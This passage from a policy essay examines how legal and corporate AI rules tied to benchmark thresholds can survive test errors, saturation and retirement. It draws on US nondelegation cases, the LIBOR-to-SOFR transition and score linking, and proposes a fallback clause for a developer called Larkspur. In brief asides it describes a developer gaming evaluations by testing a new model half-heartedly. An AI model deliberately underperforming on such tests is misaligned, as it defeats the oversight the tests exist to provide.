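Suppose a statute named Larkspur's 200-question test. Under a static reference, the statute would keep the 40 wrong answers in the marking key even after the laboratory had corrected them. Under a dynamic reference, it would adopt the correction at once, but also the 100 harder questions that lowered the same model's score from 79% to 56%. By adding those questions, the laboratory would unintentionally release the model's developer from its legal duty.

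An agency can incorporate a document into a rule by reference only if the people it affects can reasonably obtain it, but publishing test questions risks leaking them into training data. The agency could probably incorporate the testing procedure and leave the questions with a government laboratory.

Citing a test in law also doesn't fund its upkeep. The standards body ASTM earned about 62% of its 2010 revenue by selling publications, but the maintainer of a secret test can't sell copies of it. The maintainer could charge developers for running the test, but its income would then depend on the companies it tests.

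### When a private organisation can change the rule

In the United States, a dynamic reference to a private test may also be unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the federal government may not give a private person or organisation unsupervised governmental power.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1936 to a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court struck the law down because it allowed businesses to regulate their own competitors. Four years later, it upheld an amended version in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

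The Court took a similar view in 2025 in a case about the fees that telephone companies pay towards universal service. A private company makes the estimates that the Federal Communications Commission uses to set the fees. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) records that the Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. For the Court, it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

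A law that automatically adopted new editions of SWE-bench Verified would resemble the 1936 scheme, because OpenAI helped create the test and revisions by OpenAI could change its competitors' legal duties. The law would be much safer if an agency had to approve each edition, even if it approved nearly all of them.

The law is less clear on how much power a private tester can have over individual cases. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about a private authority that polices horse racing. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the authority's enforcement powers because it can investigate and impose fines without prior approval from the Federal Trade Commission. The Sixth Circuit found the Commission's later review sufficient, at least to defeat a challenge to the law as a whole. Requests for Supreme Court review of both cases were pending in September 2026. For now, the cautious choice for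 a federal AI law is to treat a private tester's result as a recommendation and have an agency decide whether the duty applies.

### How the law replaced LIBOR

The closest precedent for a retired test is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an interest rate that other contracts used as a reference. For example, a company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2%", so that its payments rose and fell with the market. A panel of large banks submitted estimates of their borrowing costs, and an administrator calculated the rate from these.

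According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023), more than $200 trillion worth of contracts used LIBOR. But after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, banks did much less of the borrowing that LIBOR was meant to measure, so the panel of banks that submitted rates had few real transactions to base them on. Investigators also found that some banks had manipulated their submissions. In 2017, the UK regulator announced that the remaining panel banks would keep LIBOR going until the end of 2021. The main US dollar rates lasted until 30 June 2023.

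Many contracts had no usable plan for the end of LIBOR. Some had no fallback. Others required somebody to ask banks for quotes, which was much like the method already failing, or to use an old LIBOR figure, which would have turned a changing rate into a fixed one.

Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022 to deal with these contracts. Under the Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, the outcome depends on what the contract provides:

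- If the contract names a workable replacement rate, that rate applies.
- If it authorises somebody to choose a replacement, that person may choose. If they don't choose in time, the official replacement applies.
- If it has no fallback, or only a poll of banks or an old LIBOR figure, the official replacement applies automatically.

The official replacement is based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. SOFR had usually been lower than LIBOR, so the Act adds a fixed adjustment for each loan period, such as 0.26161 percentage points for three-month LIBOR. The law firm Cassels explains that the adjustments come from the median gap between the two rates over five years.

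If the SOFR-based rate is 4%, a borrower who used to pay three-month LIBOR plus 2% now pays 4 + 0.26161 + 2, or about 6.26%. The adjustment won't match what the gap would have been on any particular day, but borrower and lender have nothing to argue about. The regulator's announcement of 5 March 2021 fixed the adjustments for derivatives contracts more than two years before the switch, according to a newsletter from the ARRC (2021), the committee of private firms that led the US transition.

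Another part of the U.S. Code protects people from being sued for using the official rate. It also stops either side from cancelling the contract because of the change.

A rule tied to an AI test needs to allow for the test becoming useless before people stop running it. Contracts tied to LIBOR faced a similar problem. The ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) distinguishes contracts that switched to another rate once LIBOR stopped representing the market from those that switched only when publication ended. The second kind might stay on "synthetic" LIBOR, a temporary substitute that regulators considered unrepresentative. Epoch AI still tracks SWE-bench Verified despite labelling it flawed, so a fallback clause that applied only when nobody ran the test would not yet have taken effect.

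In its closing report, the ARRC advised firms to check that a reference rate is robust before using it and to include suitable fallback language in every contract that depends on one.

### Where AI tests differ from interest rates

SOFR works because people borrow money every day anyway, and the New York Fed only has to collect the rates they pay. But a model's full ability appears only when a tester works to bring it out, and the tester's organisation often has a financial interest in the score. AI scores are therefore more like LIBOR than SOFR, and replacing the test will not remove that problem.

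The interest-rate benchmarks LIBOR and SOFR were both annual percentages, and analysts could compare them over several years. But two AI tests may have different questions and scales, and only a few models may have been scored on both. The gap between the scores might be 5 points for a weak model and 30 for a strong one, so a fixed adjustment could be badly wrong.

An error in an AI threshold also has different consequences from an error in a LIBOR adjustment. If the adjustment is slightly too high, the lender gains what the borrower loses, so a median is a reasonable compromise. But an AI threshold that is too high saves the developer some expense while the public bears the risk, so a replacement threshold should be set cautiously rather than in the middle of the plausible range.

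Lenders also had almost six years to prepare, whereas a new version of an AI test can become outdated within months, as METR's did.

### Choosing a new test and a new line

The simplest fallback is to name a successor test in advance. If Larkspur's framework named one, the company could switch to it on the day the laboratory closed. But the successor may fail too, as SWE-bench Pro did soon after OpenAI recommended it. The successor also needs its own threshold, because scoring 70% on one test may require much more ability than scoring 70% on another.

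Statisticians can estimate a matching threshold from models that have taken both tests, a method known as *linking*. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 18% |
| B | 55% | 34% |
| C | 65% | 26% |
| D | 75% | 42% |

The average is 60% on the old test and 30% on the new one. The old scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points compared with 8.9, so one point on the old test corresponds to about 0.8 points on the new one. The old threshold of 70% is 10 points above the old average. The matching threshold is therefore 30 + 0.8 × 10, or 38%.

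Four models are too few for much confidence in that figure. The same calculation gives about 35% without model B and about 41% without model C. A cautious regulator might choose 35%.

Linking also has to happen while the old test still distinguishes between models. If all four models scored between 95% and 96%, the differences would be mostly luck. Developers would need to keep older models available, since METR could re-estimate fewer than half of the models it had measured earlier.

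A developer shouldn't link its own threshold to a new test. It could raise the new threshold by testing the old models very thoroughly, and then test its next model less thoroughly.

### Letting a regulator update the rule

A legislature can leave the choice of test and threshold to a regulator. The EU's AI Act partly does this through *delegated acts*, a form of secondary legislation. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires only an annual reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the federal government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define frontier models in consultation with industry.

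*Legal Considerations* explains that a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish a final rule and wait at least another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Getting to a final rule can take several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several months for important rules. Since AI tests tend to saturate within one to three years, a new threshold could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

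Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

Naming the test in non-binding guidance would be quicker, but an agency might then struggle to punish a company that ignored it. The draft report for ACUS advises against using guidance this way. It suggests that agency staff help write private standards, so they learn of revisions early and can ask for changes. Government staff could do the same with the organisations that maintain AI tests.

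Making updates easier also has a disadvantage. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework and warns that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. She defends public consultation as a protection against this, even though it is slow.

The rule also has to cover the period before the regulator decides. The final version of California's SB 1047 did this well by keeping the old compute threshold in force until a state agency set a new one. The 2023 executive order used 10^26 operations as a temporary definition while the Commerce Department prepared its own.

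OpenAI's proposal has the opposite default. Developers would have to submit a model to CAISI for evaluation before release, but could release it if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed CAISI could fail to hold back any models. She also warns that overriding state laws before CAISI has working evaluation methods could leave a period with no effective rule.

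### Backup measures, defaults and expiry dates

A rule can list several tests and apply the duty if a model reaches the threshold on any of them. Suppose each of three tests has a 40% chance of becoming useless within two years. If those chances were independent, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one test still worked after two years. But similar tests tend to saturate together, so a rule works better if it combines different kinds of evidence, such as written questions, laboratory trials and attempts by experts to misuse the model.

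This makes testing more expensive and false alarms more common. But a rule that applied only when a model reached the threshold on every test would stop working if any one test were lost.

A legislature could also apply the duty to every covered model until its developer shows that the model is below the threshold. The EU's presumption of systemic risk works roughly this way. If a test disappears, the developer has to find other evidence, which gives it a reason to support a better test. The burden falls on developers of harmless models, especially small companies that can't afford a laboratory trial. If the regulator accepts no other evidence, they may be unable to escape the duty.

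Finally, an expiry date forces somebody to reconsider the threshold. If the duty itself expires, its opponents only have to block its renewal. It is safer to keep the duty and let the exemption for low-scoring models expire.

### A model clause

A company framework like Larkspur's names a particular evaluation, so it needs to provide for replacing it. The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU don't need such a provision because they don't name one. In the clause below, "the reviewer" is an outside organisation with no financial interest in Larkspur or its competitors.

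1. Larkspur will not release a model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get weapons advice from it. Larkspur may omit this step only if it shows that the model cannot give a novice the kind of help a trained biologist could give.
2. A score below 70% on the 2026 edition of the 200-question test is enough to show this, unless Larkspur or the reviewer has other evidence that the model can give such help. The annex fixes the tools and the number of attempts, and the highest score counts.
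3. Larkspur will also run every new model on a backup test. The reviewer will set a matching threshold in advance, using models that have taken both tests. It will choose the lowest threshold that the results reasonably support and publish the calculation.
4. The backup test takes over if the main test becomes unavailable, or if the reviewer finds that it is faulty, that its answers have leaked, or that it no longer distinguishes between models. A new edition or another test counts only after the reviewer has approved it and set its threshold.
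5. If no approved test remains, Larkspur must complete the outside testing for every model unless the reviewer accepts other evidence under paragraph 1.
6. Paragraph 2 and any threshold on a backup test expire after two years unless the reviewer renews them. Paragraph 1 does not expire. Larkspur may change this clause only with the reviewer's agreement.

Suppose the laboratory closes and Larkspur's next model is much better at biology. Under the original clause, the company could release it at once because the model would have no score. Under the new clause, the backup test applies. If its threshold is 35% and the model scores 52%, the model goes to the outside testers. If the backup test is no longer available either, the model still goes to them under paragraph 5.

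The new clause also stops Larkspur from choosing whichever edition gives the lowest score. When the laboratory adds 100 harder questions and the model's score falls to 56%, that score doesn't count until the reviewer has set a threshold for the new edition.

The 40 wrong answers in the marking key are harder to deal with. Suppose the faulty key had cost every model those 40 marks. To score 70% on the old edition, a model then had to answer 140 of the 160 sound questions correctly, or 87.5%. Linking would set the corrected edition's threshold at 87.5%, and the model that scored 79% would avoid outside testing. But if Larkspur originally chose 70% because it thought a model that could answer 70% of sound questions was dangerous, the threshold should stay at 70% and the model should go to the testers. Linking keeps a rule as strict as it was, so it also keeps any mistakes in the rule. The reviewer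 would have to return to the description in paragraph 1 and decide which threshold fits it better.

If every model scores at least 95% on the main test, none can use it to avoid outside testing, so saturation doesn't let a dangerous model skip that testing. The reviewer can then switch to the backup test, which may again identify models that don't need the extra four weeks. The linked threshold is useful only if enough models took both tests before the main one saturated.

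The clause depends heavily on the reviewer, who needs money, expertise and access to unreleased models. Larkspur could also test a model half-heartedly and still comply with the annex, so the reviewer should be able to repeat the test with better tools.

Paragraph 6 may be difficult to enforce in a company framework, because SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks without anyone's approval. A legislature could instead put the clause in a statute and make a government agency the reviewer. In a federal law, making an agency the reviewer would also reduce the risk of unlawfully delegating the decision to a private organisation. But the agency would need explicit authority to change both the test and the threshold, and a deadline for doing so.
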